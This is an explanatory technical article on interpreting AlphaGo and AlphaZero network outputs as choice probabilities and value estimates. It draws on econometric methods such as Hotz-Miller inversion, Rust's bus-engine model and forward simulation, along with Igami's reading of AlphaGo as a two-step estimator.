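# Reading a game-playing network's outputs as estimates of choice probabilities and values

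## What policy and value outputs are, and what it would mean to interpret them

The company DeepMind built the programs AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaZero, which plays Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Both choose moves with the help of neural networks, which are large adjustable formulas that take a position as input and return numbers. The policy output is a list of probabilities, one for each legal move. The value output is a single number, a forecast of the game's result from that position. AlphaGo uses separate networks for the two outputs, while AlphaZero uses one network for both.

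Suppose the policy output for some position puts 70% on one move and 20% on another. An observer might want to infer how much better the first move is, and according to whom. Economists often make this kind of inference about people, using a method that Hotz and Miller published in 1993 to work back from how often people pick each option to how much they value it. Whether the same inference makes sense for a game-playing network depends on where the percentages came from and whose valuation is in question. The percentages might describe the people whose games were used in training, the program's own later play, or, least plausibly, a perfect player.

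### States, actions and values

The definitions come from *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced AlphaGo. The paper covers games in which two players alternate turns, both see the whole position, and one player's gain is the other's loss. A state, s, is everything needed to apply the rules from that point: the pieces on the board, whose turn it is, and, in chess, details such as castling rights and how often the position has occurred. An action, a, is a legal move. The rules determine the next state, f(s,a), with no element of chance. The only payoff comes at the end of the game and is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, or 0 for a draw. The variable z is this payoff from the perspective of the player to move in s.

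A policy, p(a|s), is a rule that attaches a probability to every legal move in every state. The value of a state under a policy is the average final payoff when both players choose all their remaining moves by that policy:

v_p(s) = E[ z | s, both players follow p ]

The subscript matters because the same board has different values under different policies. An endgame that the stronger side would always win between grandmasters may be close to even between beginners. The symbol v*(s) denotes the value under perfect play by both sides. Since nothing in these games is random, v* can only be −1, 0 or +1, so a value output of 0.4 cannot literally be a perfect-play value. It is an average over games in which players sometimes make mistakes, or over similar positions that the network does not distinguish.

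The choice-specific value, Q(s,a), is the expected payoff from playing a in s and following the stated policy afterwards. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from behaviour, give the general formula: the immediate reward of the action, plus the discounted expected value of the state it leads to. In a board game there is no reward before the end and no discounting, so only the value of the next state remains. That value, however, belongs to the opponent, who now has the move. If a move leads to a position worth 0.4 to the opponent, it is worth −0.4 to the player who made it. Hence the change of sign:

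Q_p(s,a) = −v_p( f(s,a) )

The value of a state under a policy p is the average of its choice-specific values, weighted by the policy's probabilities: v_p(s) = Σ_a p(a|s) Q_p(s,a). Under perfect play, the value is a maximum instead of an average: v*(s) = max_a [ −v*(f(s,a)) ].

A value difference is the gap between two choice-specific values in the same state. If move a leaves the opponent with a position worth −0.30 and move b leaves one worth −0.20, then Q(s,a) is 0.30, Q(s,b) is 0.20, and the value difference is 0.10 in favour of a. In a game without draws, a player with win probability w has an expected payoff of v = w − (1 − w) = 2w − 1. This gives w = (1 + v)/2, so a value difference of 0.10 is five percentage points of win probability. If draws are possible, (1 + v)/2 is the chance of winning plus half the chance of drawing, so v = 0 could mean either a certain draw or a 50% chance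 each of winning and losing.

Published papers use different conventions for values, which can mislead readers who compare numbers across them. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017), the AlphaGo Zero paper, describes v as the current player's probability of winning, but the training procedure fits v to results of −1 and +1, so a reader has to halve it and add 0.5 to get a probability. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues), the published AlphaZero paper, plots values from White's side on a scale of 0 to 100, whoever is to move. A position worth −0.4 to Black, with Black to move, is 70 on that scale.

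### What training fits each output to

Nobody managed to write good rules by hand for judging Go positions. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts that programs had to learn this from data, at first from databases of games and eventually from games a program played against itself. This history produced three training regimes, and an output of 70% has a different source in each.

Imitation is the simplest training regime. The network is shown a position from a recorded game, and its weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) are changed to raise the logarithm of the probability it gives to the move the player made. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the best achievable fit is the share of recorded players who choose each move in each state. Economists call this share a conditional choice probability (CCP), the probability that a decision maker picks a given action, given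 the state an observer can see. A 70% on a move is therefore a forecast that roughly seven in ten players like the recorded ones would make that move in that position. AlphaGo's imitation network learned from 30 million positions on an online Go server, and its top choice matched the expert's move in 57.0% of positions it had not seen. A value output can learn from the same records, with the result of each game as its target.

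Reinforcement learning from self-play results drops the human target. Silver and colleagues started a second AlphaGo policy network as a copy of the imitation network and had it play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. After each game, the update for every move was proportional to

z · ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂ρ

where ρ stands for the network's weights. In words, moves from won games became more probable and moves from lost games less so. No list of correct probabilities enters anywhere. The objective is the expected result, and a policy maximises that by putting everything on the best move (or sharing it in any way at all among equally good ones). A 70/20 split in such a network may owe a lot to where training started and when it stopped. The resulting network beat the imitation network in more than 80% of their games, yet the imitation network worked better as a guide for AlphaGo's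 search. The AlphaGo team's guess at the reason was that "humans select a diverse beam of promising moves", whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on one. The value network, for its part, learned from the results of games that the reinforced policy played against itself. Its target is thus v_p for that policy, and not for the human players whose moves began the process.

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero train by self-play with tree search. Before each move, the program runs a fixed number of simulations, 1,600 in AlphaGo Zero's training and 800 in AlphaZero's. Each simulation starts from the current position and moves down a tree of possible continuations. At every step it follows the move with the highest sum of two terms: the average evaluation of the positions reached so far through that move, and a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N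 is the number of earlier simulations that took it. The bonus directs early simulations towards moves the network rates as probable, and it shrinks as those moves are visited more. When the simulation reaches a position not yet in the tree, it stops, the network evaluates that position, and the program updates the averages along the path with the new value. After the last simulation, the program converts visit counts into search probabilities, π, with each move's probability proportional to N^(1/τ). The temperature τ controls how strongly the probabilities favour the most visited move; at τ = 1, each move's probability is its share of the visits.

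The prior policy is the network's output before any search, and the search policy, π, is calculated from the visit counts after the search. Silver and colleagues call the search a policy improvement operator because π usually picks much stronger moves than the prior does. In their AlphaGo Zero tournament, the network without search, always playing its most probable move, had an Elo rating of 3,055, and the full program with search had 5,185. A player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about three games in four.

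Training then pulls the prior towards the search policy and the value output towards the results of the games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, the first AlphaZero paper, give the quantity that training minimises:

l = (z − v)² − Σ_a π_a log p_a + c‖θ‖²

The squared error (z − v)² trains the value output. Suppose the player to move wins 70% of games from similar positions and loses the rest. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the mean result is 0.4, which is the value output that minimizes the average squared error. The middle term is the cross-entropy between the search probabilities and the policy output. If the search probabilities for three moves are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a policy output of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gives a cross-entropy of about 0.89. The minimum, about 0.80, is reached only when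 the policy output matches all three search probabilities, not just the highest. The last term, where θ is the weights and c is a small constant, penalizes large weights to limit overfitting.

In AlphaZero, then, a policy output of 70% for a move is a prediction that about 560 of 800 search simulations will start with that move. A move at 20% would get about 160. Those counts depend on the evaluations of the moves, but also on the size of the exploration bonus, the number of simulations, and the random noise that the program adds to the prior at the root of the tree so that it tries unlikely moves too.

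The AlphaGo Zero team also compared two networks that had the same design but took their training targets from different sources. They trained one on human games and the other by self-play. The human-trained network was better at predicting professionals' moves and the results of professionals' games, but the self-play program overtook it in playing strength within a day of training. Both networks output a list of probabilities and a number between −1 and 1, but this shared format does not determine what those figures estimate.

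### Structural and reduced-form readings

Economists commonly distinguish between ways of using a fitted choice probability. The standard example is Rust's *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (1987), which models the decisions of Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance at the bus company of Madison, Wisconsin. As the economist Iskhakov describes the set-up, each bus came in once a month, and Zurcher chose between ordinary maintenance and replacing the engine. An analyst with the company's records could only tabulate how often Zurcher replaced the engine at each mileage, if a summary was all they wanted. That table would be a reduced-form account, which summarises behaviour without explaining what produced it.

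A structural analyst adds a model of the decision maker. The analyst assumes that Zurcher was weighing the cost of a new engine against the rising cost of maintaining an old one, now and in later months, and looks for the costs under which his decisions make sense. This assumption lets the analyst predict choices under conditions that the records don't cover. If the price of engines doubles, the analyst can put the new price into the model and solve for what Zurcher would do. The table can't be used to predict this unless engine prices had already varied in the data. Rawat and Rust likewise say that reduced-form models can predict the effects of some changes where history contains enough variation, but do not recover preferences and do not need to assume rationality. Structural models do need that assumption, and if Zurcher was in fact following a rule of thumb from the manufacturer's handbook,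 the estimated costs may not be ones that anyone weighed.

If Zurcher looked only at mileage, his best rule would be to replace an engine at some fixed mileage and never before. But Shum, discussing Rust's paper in *Lecture notes*, points out that such a model cannot explain why one bus at 20,000 miles gets a new engine and another at the same mileage does not. Rust therefore added choice shocks, which are parts of an action's appeal that Zurcher could see and the analyst could not, such as an odd noise from one engine. With these shocks, the model gives a probability of replacement at each mileage instead of a cutoff. That probability carries information about the stakes, because the more lopsided a decision is, the larger the shock needed to change it.

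A reduced-form reading of a network's 70% describes only behaviour. Players like these choose the move seven times in ten, or the search spends seven simulations in ten on it. A structural reading takes the 70% and the 20% as evidence of how some decision maker values the two moves. Igami (2017) already makes the comparison with the bus garage in *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation*. The developer of the shogi program Bonanza fitted it to professional games, and Igami calls it an empirical model of shogi professionals in the same sense that Rust's is a model of Zurcher.

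Zurcher's costs were unknown, but the rules of Go set the payoffs, if the players care only about winning. That leaves mostly beliefs to infer, meaning how a player expects the game to go after each move. Rawat and Rust cite a similar study of professional tennis servers. It assumes that a server wants to win the game, and infers from the directions of the serves what the server believes about the chances of winning. Such beliefs can be wrong. If 70% of strong amateurs play a move that loses by force and 20% find the one that wins, a structural reading may describe the amateurs' beliefs quite accurately and still rank the losing move above the winning one.

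Igami holds that the original AlphaGo amounted to the economists' two-step procedure, with the imitation network estimating choice probabilities and the value network estimating the corresponding values. Another view is that a policy output is a product of its training algorithm, so a self-play network's probabilities reflect visit counts, noise and the length of training, and need not reflect any decision maker's valuations. A more general doubt applies even to a network that predicts human moves perfectly. Different combinations of payoffs, beliefs and choice shocks can lead to exactly the same choices, and when they do, an observer cannot tell from the network's predictions which combination is the true one.

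## How choice probabilities are turned back into value differences

### From a best action to a choice probability

Without choice shocks, someone in state s would always take the action with the highest Q(s,a), so two buses with the same mileage would always get the same treatment. In Zurcher's records, buses with the same mileage sometimes got different treatment.

If people optimise strictly, their choices also can't be used to measure how much better one action is than another, because they choose the better action with probability 1 whether the difference in value is small or large.

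Choice shocks deal with both difficulties. The decision maker now takes the action with the highest total

Q(s,a) + ε(a)

where ε(a) is the choice shock for action a. Rawat and Rust point out that the chooser is still a strict optimiser, who sees every shock and never randomises. Only the observer, who sees s and not the shocks, has to work with probabilities. Those probabilities depend on how far one action leads another.

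To derive a formula from this idea, economists make three assumptions about the shocks. First, they assume additivity, meaning that each shock is added to the payoff of its action and does not interact with the state. Second, they assume conditional independence, meaning that, given the state, this month's shocks carry no information about next month's and affect the next state only through the action taken. This is a strong assumption. An engine that makes an odd noise in March will probably still make it in April, and a chess player who has prepared an opening at home has a private reason to prefer certain moves for many turns. Rawat and Rust acknowledge that economists make this assumption for computational convenience. Third, the analyst chooses the probability distribution of the shocks in advance.

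Under these assumptions, a decision with long-term consequences can be treated as a one-off choice. Q(s,a) accounts for all the future consequences of an action, and the action's current shock is added to it. The observer only has to work out how often each action's total is highest.

### The logit formula and its inverse

The usual distribution for the shocks is the type 1 extreme-value, or Gumbel, distribution. Apart from a constant shift that makes the average shock zero, the probability that a shock is below x is exp(−exp(−x/σ)). The standard deviation of the shocks is about 1.28 times the scale, σ.

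Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, derives the choice probabilities for σ = 1, and the steps are the same for any σ. Write u for exp(−x/σ). The probability that the total for some action b is below x is then exp(−u·exp(Q(s,b)/σ)). The shocks are independent across actions, so the probability that every rival of action a is below x is the product of such terms. Multiply that product by the density of a's own total at x, and integrate over all x. With S for the sum of exp(Q(s,b)/σ) over all the actions, the integral becomes

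p(a|s) = ∫₀^∞ exp(Q(s,a)/σ) · exp(−uS) du = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / S

Economists call this the multinomial logit formula, and machine-learning researchers call it the softmax. As σ shrinks towards zero, the best action's probability goes to 1, as in strict optimisation, and as σ grows, all the actions become equally likely.

The inversion takes one line of algebra. Divide the formula for action a by the formula for action b. The sum S is the same in both, so it cancels, and taking logarithms leaves

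σ log[ p(a|s) / p(b|s) ] = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)

The left side contains only choice probabilities and the scale σ, and the right side is the value difference. Many authors, including Kang, set σ to 1 and omit it, which is harmless unless someone reads the result in units of money or games won.

Suppose a position has three moves, which players choose with probabilities 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. We count a win as 1 and a loss as 0, ignore draws, and assume for now that Q is the probability of winning. The log ratio of the first move's probability to the second's is log(0.70/0.20) = 1.253, and to the third's, log(0.70/0.10) = 1.946. Converting these log ratios into differences in Q depends on σ.

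| Move | Choice probability | Log ratio of first move to this one | Gap below first move, σ = 0.1 | Gap below first move, σ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.20 | 1.253 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| Third | 0.10 | 1.946 | 0.195 | 0.097 |

With σ = 0.1, the second move costs a player 12.5 percentage points of win probability and the third costs 19.5. Halving σ halves both gaps, and the three choice probabilities are exactly as they were. (On the scale from −1 to 1 that AlphaGo's value output uses, σ and all the gaps double.)

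The implied value difference depends only on the ratio of the probabilities, so a drop from 20% to 10% implies the same loss of value as a drop from 2% to 1%. This makes the method sensitive to small errors in the probabilities of rare actions. If the true probability of a move is 0.1% and the estimate is 0.2%, the estimate is off by only 0.1 percentage points, but the implied gap is off by 0.069 at σ = 0.1, more than half the gap between the first and second moves above.

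### Other shock distributions

The logit formula is a special case with a simple inverse. More generally, Hotz and Miller (1993) prove in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models* that, for any given state, the mapping from value differences to choice probabilities can be inverted whenever the shocks have a joint probability density. Two different sets of value differences therefore cannot produce the same probabilities under the same shock distribution.

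In their proof, Hotz and Miller hold the value of one reference action fixed. If another action's value rises slightly, its probability rises, and the probabilities of the other actions fall by the same total amount. Part of that fall is in the reference action's probability, so the effect on the action's own probability is larger than the combined effect on all the other non-reference actions. Any table of effects with this property has an inverse, and Hotz and Miller extend the argument from small changes to large ones.

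The inverse therefore exists, but its form depends on the distribution of the shocks. With two actions and normal shocks, the value difference is the standard deviation of the difference between the shocks, multiplied by the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p(a|s). If a player chooses a move 70% of the time, the logit formula with σ = 0.1 gives a value difference of 0.085, and normal shocks with the same spread give 0.095. At 99%, the logit formula gives the larger value, 0.460 compared with 0.422. These differences are modest, and an analyst might well accept them.

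Unequal shocks distort the recovered values more. Suppose three moves have equal value, but the shock to the first is symmetric and very large, while the shocks to the other two are tiny. The player takes the first move whenever its shock is positive, about half the time, and takes each of the others about a quarter of the time. An analyst who applied the logit formula would conclude that the first move is better by 0.69σ. The first move would still be the most popular even if its value were slightly below that of the others. Hotz and Miller's theorem also covers this case, but only if the analyst knows that the shocks are unequal.

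### Solving the problem once per guess, or not at all

Value differences are often a stepping stone. Rust wanted Zurcher's costs, and costs enter Q in a roundabout way, through every later decision about the same bus. Let r(s,a) be the payoff this month and β the discount factor, the weight on a payoff that arrives one month later. Let W(s) be the expected total from the best action in state s, before the shocks arrive. With extreme-value shocks,

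Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β E[ W(s′) ],  W(s) = σ log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/σ)

where s′ is next month's state. Each Q depends on W in later states, and W depends on Q, so the analyst has to solve for all the states together.

Rust's full-solution method, the nested fixed point algorithm, does this inside a search. The analyst guesses the costs, solves the equations for Q, computes the choice probabilities from the logit formula, and checks how probable they make the recorded decisions. The analyst then adjusts the guess and solves the equations again. The simplest way to solve them is to feed each approximation back in, which multiplies the error by at most β per round. With β = 0.99, this is guaranteed to halve the error in about 69 rounds. A faster method, policy iteration, needs only a few rounds, but according to Rawat and Rust the work in each grows with the cube of the number of states. A bus model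 with 90 mileage categories needs about 729,000 operations per round, and a model with a million states would need about 10¹⁸.

Hotz and Miller noticed that the records already contain the solution. If Zurcher was solving this problem, he replaced engines at each mileage as often as the solved equations would predict at his true costs. An analyst can therefore estimate the choice probabilities from those frequencies and use them in place of the solution.

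The analyst first estimates the probability of each action in a state by dividing the number of times the decision maker took that action there by the number of visits to the state. If visits are sparse, Hotz and Miller average over similar states. The analyst estimates the probabilities of moving from one state to another in the same way. This method works only if the analyst sees every lasting factor that the decision maker sees, so Hotz and Miller exclude hidden state variables, such as a worker's private opinion of a job. They also exclude common shocks, which push everyone in the same direction at once. A fashion for some opening would be such a shock in records of Go games.

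### The second step

The second step needs an expression for the future that uses only estimated probabilities. The logit formula supplies one. Taking logarithms of it and rearranging gives

W(s) = Q(s,a) − σ log p(a|s)

for every action a. The term −σ log p(a|s) is the average size of the shock to action a on the occasions when the decision maker chooses a. Shocks average zero overall, but people do not choose at random. They take an unpopular action only when something out of sight speaks strongly for it. In the three-move example with σ = 0.1, the average shock behind a choice of the first move is 0.036, behind the second 0.161, and behind the third 0.230. Weighted by how often players choose each move, that comes to 0.080.

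(Hotz and Miller's version of the term is γ − log p, where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. Their shocks have that average instead of zero, and a scale of 1.)

Q now splits into a part from observed payoffs and a part from shocks still to come, Q = Q_r + Q_ε. Rawat and Rust give the two equations, which in slightly shortened notation are

Q_r(s,a) = r(s,a) + β E[ Q_r(s′,a′) ]

Q_ε(s,a) = β E[ −σ log p(a′|s′) + Q_ε(s′,a′) ]

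The averages run over the next state s′ and the next action a′, which the decision maker takes with probability p(a′|s′). The equations no longer contain a maximisation and are linear, and the unknown costs appear only in the one for Q_r.

This saves the most computation when the payoff is a weighted sum of known quantities. In a version of the bus model that Hotz and Miller later used with two co-authors, replacing an engine has a fixed cost, and keeping one has a cost proportional to its mileage. Q_r is then the negative of the replacement cost times the expected discounted number of replacements, minus the mileage cost times the expected discounted mileage on engines that stay in service. Neither expected quantity depends on the costs, so the analyst computes both only once for every state and action. The analyst then subtracts the future-shock part from the log ratio of the probabilities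 of replacing and keeping at each mileage, and fits the two costs to the remainder by ordinary regression, with one data point per mileage category.

The two-step estimates are noisier than Rust's because errors from the counting step carry over into the estimated costs. Rawat and Rust describe a remedy by Aguirregabiria and Mira, which uses the estimated costs to compute new choice probabilities and then repeats the second step. If the estimates converge as this process is repeated, they match those from the full-solution method applied to the choice data. To predict behaviour under new conditions, such as a doubled engine price, an analyst usually still has to solve the full problem, but only once for each new set of conditions.

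Hotz and Miller applied their method to contraception, using a 1975 survey of married couples in the United States. Couples could choose no contraception, a temporary method or sterilisation. Once a couple has chosen sterilisation, no later choice affects how many children they have, so its value is easy to write down. W in next year's state is that value minus σ times the log of the probability of sterilisation in that state. The analyst therefore needs no choice probabilities beyond next year's.

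A flexible summary of the couples' choices was about as easy to fit as an ordinary logit model. Because the new method took little computation, it was easier to find out that the economic model was wrong. Statistical tests rejected every structural version that Hotz and Miller tried, and the estimated annual spending per child was implausibly low.

The shock term also affects the three-move example, where Q was the probability of winning. In the full model, Q includes Q_ε, so a difference in Q equals a difference in win probability only if future shocks are worth the same after each move. A move that leads to a position with many tempting options would get a higher Q because of those options. This is appropriate if the shocks are tastes, such as a liking for attacking play, because the player enjoys them. If the shocks are errors of judgement, the player gains nothing from future ones, and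 only Q_r describes what the move achieves.

Kang proves that the same equations describe a decision maker who has no shocks but receives a bonus for being unpredictable. The bonus is σ times the entropy of the choice probabilities, or −σ Σ p log p, and for the three moves this bonus is the same 0.080. No one can distinguish the two decision makers from a record of states and actions.

### Forward simulation

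Most problems have no last action like sterilisation, so the equations for Q_r and Q_ε involve every state that could ever follow, which may be too many to list. *A Simulation Estimator for Dynamic Models of Discrete Choice* (Hotz, Miller and colleagues, 1994) replaces the full list with sampled futures.

To value an action in some state, the analyst assumes that the decision maker takes it and draws the next state at random from the estimated transition probabilities. The analyst then draws an action from the estimated choice probabilities, and continues drawing states and actions to the end of the horizon. The discounted payoffs along the path, with the −σ log p terms added, give one estimate of the action's value. The analyst does the same for every other action and takes the differences between the estimates. If the problem has no natural end, the analyst can stop the path once discounting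 has made the remaining terms negligible.

The simulated choices are drawn from the estimated choice probabilities and do not depend on the payoffs under investigation. The analyst can therefore draw the paths once and reuse them, since each new guess at the payoffs changes only the values assigned to events along those paths. One path per action is enough in a large sample, because the random variation between paths averages out across observations. Using two paths per action halves the variance that comes from simulation.

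A board game fits this scheme if the opponent's choice probabilities replace the transition probabilities, because the opponent moves between a player's turns. Khwaja and Srivastava (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Computationally Efficient Conditional Choice Simulation Estimation*, show that forward simulation is a special case of reinforcement learning's Monte Carlo value estimation, in which a program plays many continuations to the end and averages the results. Ordinary forward simulation uses each path to value only the action at its start. Khwaja and Srivastava also update the values of the states and actions later on the path, and in a model with about 5.77 million states their method was 6 to 14 times faster.

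Hotz and colleagues tested their estimator on data simulated from Rust's bus model, so they knew the true costs. In the harder of their two settings, the true replacement cost was 8 and the true mileage cost was 0.09. Engines with low mileage were almost never replaced. The monthly probability of replacement started at about 0.03% and did not reach 1% until the fortieth of 90 mileage categories. The table gives average estimates over 100 samples, with the replacement cost first.

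| Method | 10,000 bus-months | 50,000 bus-months |
|---|---|---|
| Full solution (maximum likelihood) | 8.04 and 0.090 | 8.03 and 0.090 |
| Simulation, with raw frequencies | 6.51 and 0.066 | 7.58 and 0.083 |
| Simulation, with frequencies smoothed across nearby mileages | 7.50 and 0.077 | 7.88 and 0.087 |
| Simulation, with true probabilities in the log ratios | 7.97 and 0.087 | 7.99 and 0.089 |

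With raw frequencies and the smaller samples, the estimated replacement cost was 19% too low. For the last row, Hotz and colleagues put the true replacement probabilities into the log ratios and left the simulated futures unchanged, which removed almost all of the error. The error therefore came mainly from the estimated probabilities used in the inversion rather than from the simulation. Many mileage categories had no replacements in the sample. The log ratio is undefined for a frequency of zero, so Hotz and colleagues had to drop those categories, which they suspected was a source of the bias.

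Smoothing helped in this setting, but it mostly made the results worse in the other one, where replacement was cheap and few buses reached high mileages. Discarding the sparse categories worked better there. The inversion is accurate only if the estimated probabilities of uncommon actions are accurate, and these can be poor even when the estimate scores very well on most measures of predictive accuracy.

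### Level and scale

Even perfect choice probabilities do not determine the level of Q, which has to come from another source. Adding the same amount to the value of every action in a state multiplies each term in the logit formula by the same factor, which cancels. A position where all three moves probably win can therefore produce the same choice probabilities as one where all three probably lose. Similarly, different payoffs can produce the same behaviour.

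One known value fixes the additive constant within a state. If game records show that the first of the three moves wins 60% of the time, then with σ = 0.1 the second has a value of 0.475 and the third 0.405. The average over the players' actual choices is 0.556, which should be the forecast of results from this position. W, which also counts the shocks, is 0.636, higher by the same 0.080 as before. Anyone comparing a value recovered from choices with a value fitted to results needs to know whether they have the average or W.

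Economists seldom have a win rate to hand, and usually assume instead that they know the payoff of one anchor action in every state. Kang shows how this fixes the level throughout. If the anchor action a₀ has a payoff of zero, then

W(s) = −σ log p(a₀|s) + β E[ W(s′) | s, a₀ ]

and, when β is below 1, this equation has exactly one solution. The assumption carries real weight. Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumed payoff is wrong, the model can still fit the observed choices perfectly while its estimated payoffs, and possibly its predictions for new conditions, are wrong.

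Choice probabilities also don't determine the scale of the values, because multiplying every Q and σ by the same number leaves the ratios Q/σ in the logit formula unchanged. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) therefore follows the standard practice of setting the scale to 1 and reporting payoffs in the resulting units. This loses little when the payoff is a shopper's satisfaction, which has no natural unit.

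Win probability has a natural unit and must lie between 0 and 1, which helps constrain σ. In the example with σ = 0.1, a move that is certain to lose lies 0.60 below the first move, so players should choose it e⁻⁶ times as often as the first move, or about 0.17% of the time. A Go position can easily have two hundred hopeless moves, and by this formula players would choose one of them about a third as often as they choose one of the three sensible moves. Strong players don't do this. A smaller σ would make the hopeless moves suitably rare, but it would also shrink the estimated value gaps between the sensible ones, and a single σ may not get both right.

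A second known value would determine σ for these moves. If the records also show a 47.5% win rate for the second move, then σ must be 0.125/1.253, or about 0.1. The formula then gives the third move a value of 0.405, which can be checked against that move's recorded win rate.

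## The case that AlphaGo was a two-step estimator

Igami begins with a model of how professionals play board games. Before a match, a player forms beliefs about the opponent's likely moves and about the chance of winning from different positions. During the match, the player looks a limited number of moves ahead and chooses the move that leads to the best chance of winning. Professionals in the same position often choose different moves, so Igami adds a choice shock to each move's value, drawn from the extreme-value distribution that gives the logit formula. Game records then have the same form as Zurcher's maintenance records, and a developer who fits a program to them faces much the same problem as an economist.

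### Deep Blue and Bonanza

Two older programs show what AlphaGo's developers did differently. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, judged a position by adding up weighted features, such as the pieces on the board and the safety of the kings. With advice from grandmasters, its developers adjusted several thousand weights by hand until the program played well enough. Igami calls the result a calibrated value function. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) defines calibration in economics as choosing parameters so that a model matches selected statistics. Deep Blue's developers instead aimed for playing strength and, by Igami's account, used no data from professional games to set the weights, so the weights don't estimate how grandmasters value positions.

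Kunihito Hoki, a chemist then at the University of Toronto, wrote the shogi program Bonanza in his spare time, and it won the computer shogi world championship in 2006. Its value function had 50 million weights, too many to set by hand. Hoki estimated them from about 5 million moves in 50,000 official professional games, and added 50,000 online games to cover rare positions. For any trial set of weights, the program searched a few moves ahead from each recorded position to get a value for every legal move. The logit formula turned these values into choice probabilities. Hoki's procedure then adjusted the weights to make the recorded moves more probable.

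Igami calls this equivalent to a finite-horizon version of Rust's full-solution method, because the program solves a decision problem for every guess at the unknowns. Rust guesses costs and solves for values, while Hoki guesses the values of the positions where the search stops. In both methods, changing the unknowns can make a choice more probable only by making it more valuable relative to the alternatives. If professionals did choose this way, Bonanza's weights describe how they valued positions.

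Neither approach worked for Go. Even professionals struggle to explain what makes a Go position good, and programmers could not find a usable list of features to weight. Go also has about 10¹⁷¹ possible states, compared with 10⁷¹ for shogi and 10⁴⁷ for chess. But strong players' moves are recorded, and a computer can easily play a game to the end and determine who won. In Igami's reading, AlphaGo's developers proceeded much as Hotz and Miller would have, estimating choice probabilities from the game records and then simulating games to find values.

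### The imitation network as a first step

AlphaGo's imitation network receives the board as 48 grids of 19 × 19 numbers. Each grid marks one feature, such as the points the opponent's stones occupy or the stones played three turns ago. The first layer applies 192 filters, each of which detects a pattern in the 5 × 5 window around every point. Each of the next eleven layers applies 3 × 3 filters to the previous layer's output, so later layers can respond to patterns that span much of the board. The last layer produces one score for each of the 361 points, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training maximises the likelihood of the recorded moves, with no penalty on large weights, and Igami points out that this is the classical maximum likelihood method.

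Igami's figures for AlphaGo differ in places from those in the original paper.

| | Igami | Silver and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded games | 160,000 | 160,000 |
| Positions, before rotations and reflections | 32 million | 29.4 million, including 1 million for testing |
| Players | Professionals, 6 to 9 dan | Players ranked 6 to 9 dan on the server |
| Weights in the imitation network | 4.6 million | About 3.9 million, counted from the layers they describe |
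| Held-out moves predicted | 55.7% | 55.4% for the network AlphaGo used, 57.0% for the best |
| Moves predicted by a simple logit | 27% | 24.2% |
| Positions for the value network | 30 million | Over 30 million |

Most of these discrepancies are harmless. Igami assumes a round figure of 200 moves per game and counts the weights as if the first layer had 192 inputs instead of 48. The 55.7% figure comes from a network whose only inputs were the stones and the recent moves, with its predictions averaged over the eight rotations and reflections of the board.

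The difference in players matters more for a structural reading. The dan ranks come from an online server, and Silver and colleagues treat them as amateur ranks. The choice probabilities therefore describe strong online players, not specifically the professionals in Igami's model. More than a third of the games were also handicap games.

The network and the simple logit differed in more than the flexibility of their formulas, so the gap between them is weaker evidence for a flexible formula than it looks. The logit learned from 8 million positions from another server, and it used small local patterns because it had to choose a move in two millionths of a second. Other tests by Silver and colleagues give clearer evidence. They gave a network of the same size only the positions of the stones, and it still predicted 47.6% of held-out moves, compared with 44.4% for the best result from any other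 research group at the time. Adding the recent moves raised this to 54.7%, and adding all the other features, which include some Go tactics, raised it only to 55.4%.

An accuracy of 55% does not show how close the network came to the true choice probabilities. If players choose three moves with probabilities 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, then even under a perfect estimate, the most probable move differs from the one played 30% of the time. The highest possible accuracy is the average probability of the most popular move, which nobody knows for these players. According to Igami, the recorded move was among the network's five most probable almost 90% of the time. This is encouraging because the value differences also depend on the probabilities of moves other than the top choice.

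### Why a flexible network suits the first step

Counting choices in each state, as an economist can with Zurcher's records, is useless for most of a Go game. Igami counts only 256 million pairs of positions and moves, even including every rotation and reflection, compared with 10¹⁷¹ states. Most positions after the opening occur only once in the records, so the raw frequency would be 100% for the move played and zero for every other move.

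The estimate has to use data from similar positions, and similarity in Go is hard to define. Two mileages are similar if the numbers are close, but moving one stone by one point can decide whether a large group survives. A neural network learns from the data which differences matter. Igami cites a 1989 theorem by Hornik, Stinchcombe and White that a large enough network can approximate any function. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a network, so accuracy on held-out games is more useful evidence. Igami sees AlphaGo as a proof of concept that economists could estimate choice probabilities this way in problems with very many states.

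Economists have since borrowed from reinforcement learning for the second step too. In *Temporal-Difference Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Adusumilli and Eckardt (2025) start from estimated choice probabilities and use reinforcement-learning methods to approximate the terms that depend on the future. Their methods can handle states that are continuous or have many dimensions. Unlike AlphaGo's developers, they use the results to estimate the unknown parameters of people's payoffs.

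Small errors in the first step could still matter. Silver and colleagues played their imitation network, without search, against a larger one. The smaller network's accuracy was 55.4% and the larger one's was 55.9%, yet the larger network won 67% of the games. A small difference in accuracy can therefore have a large effect on who wins after a couple of hundred moves, and the second step depends on who wins.

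### What "structural interpretability" means

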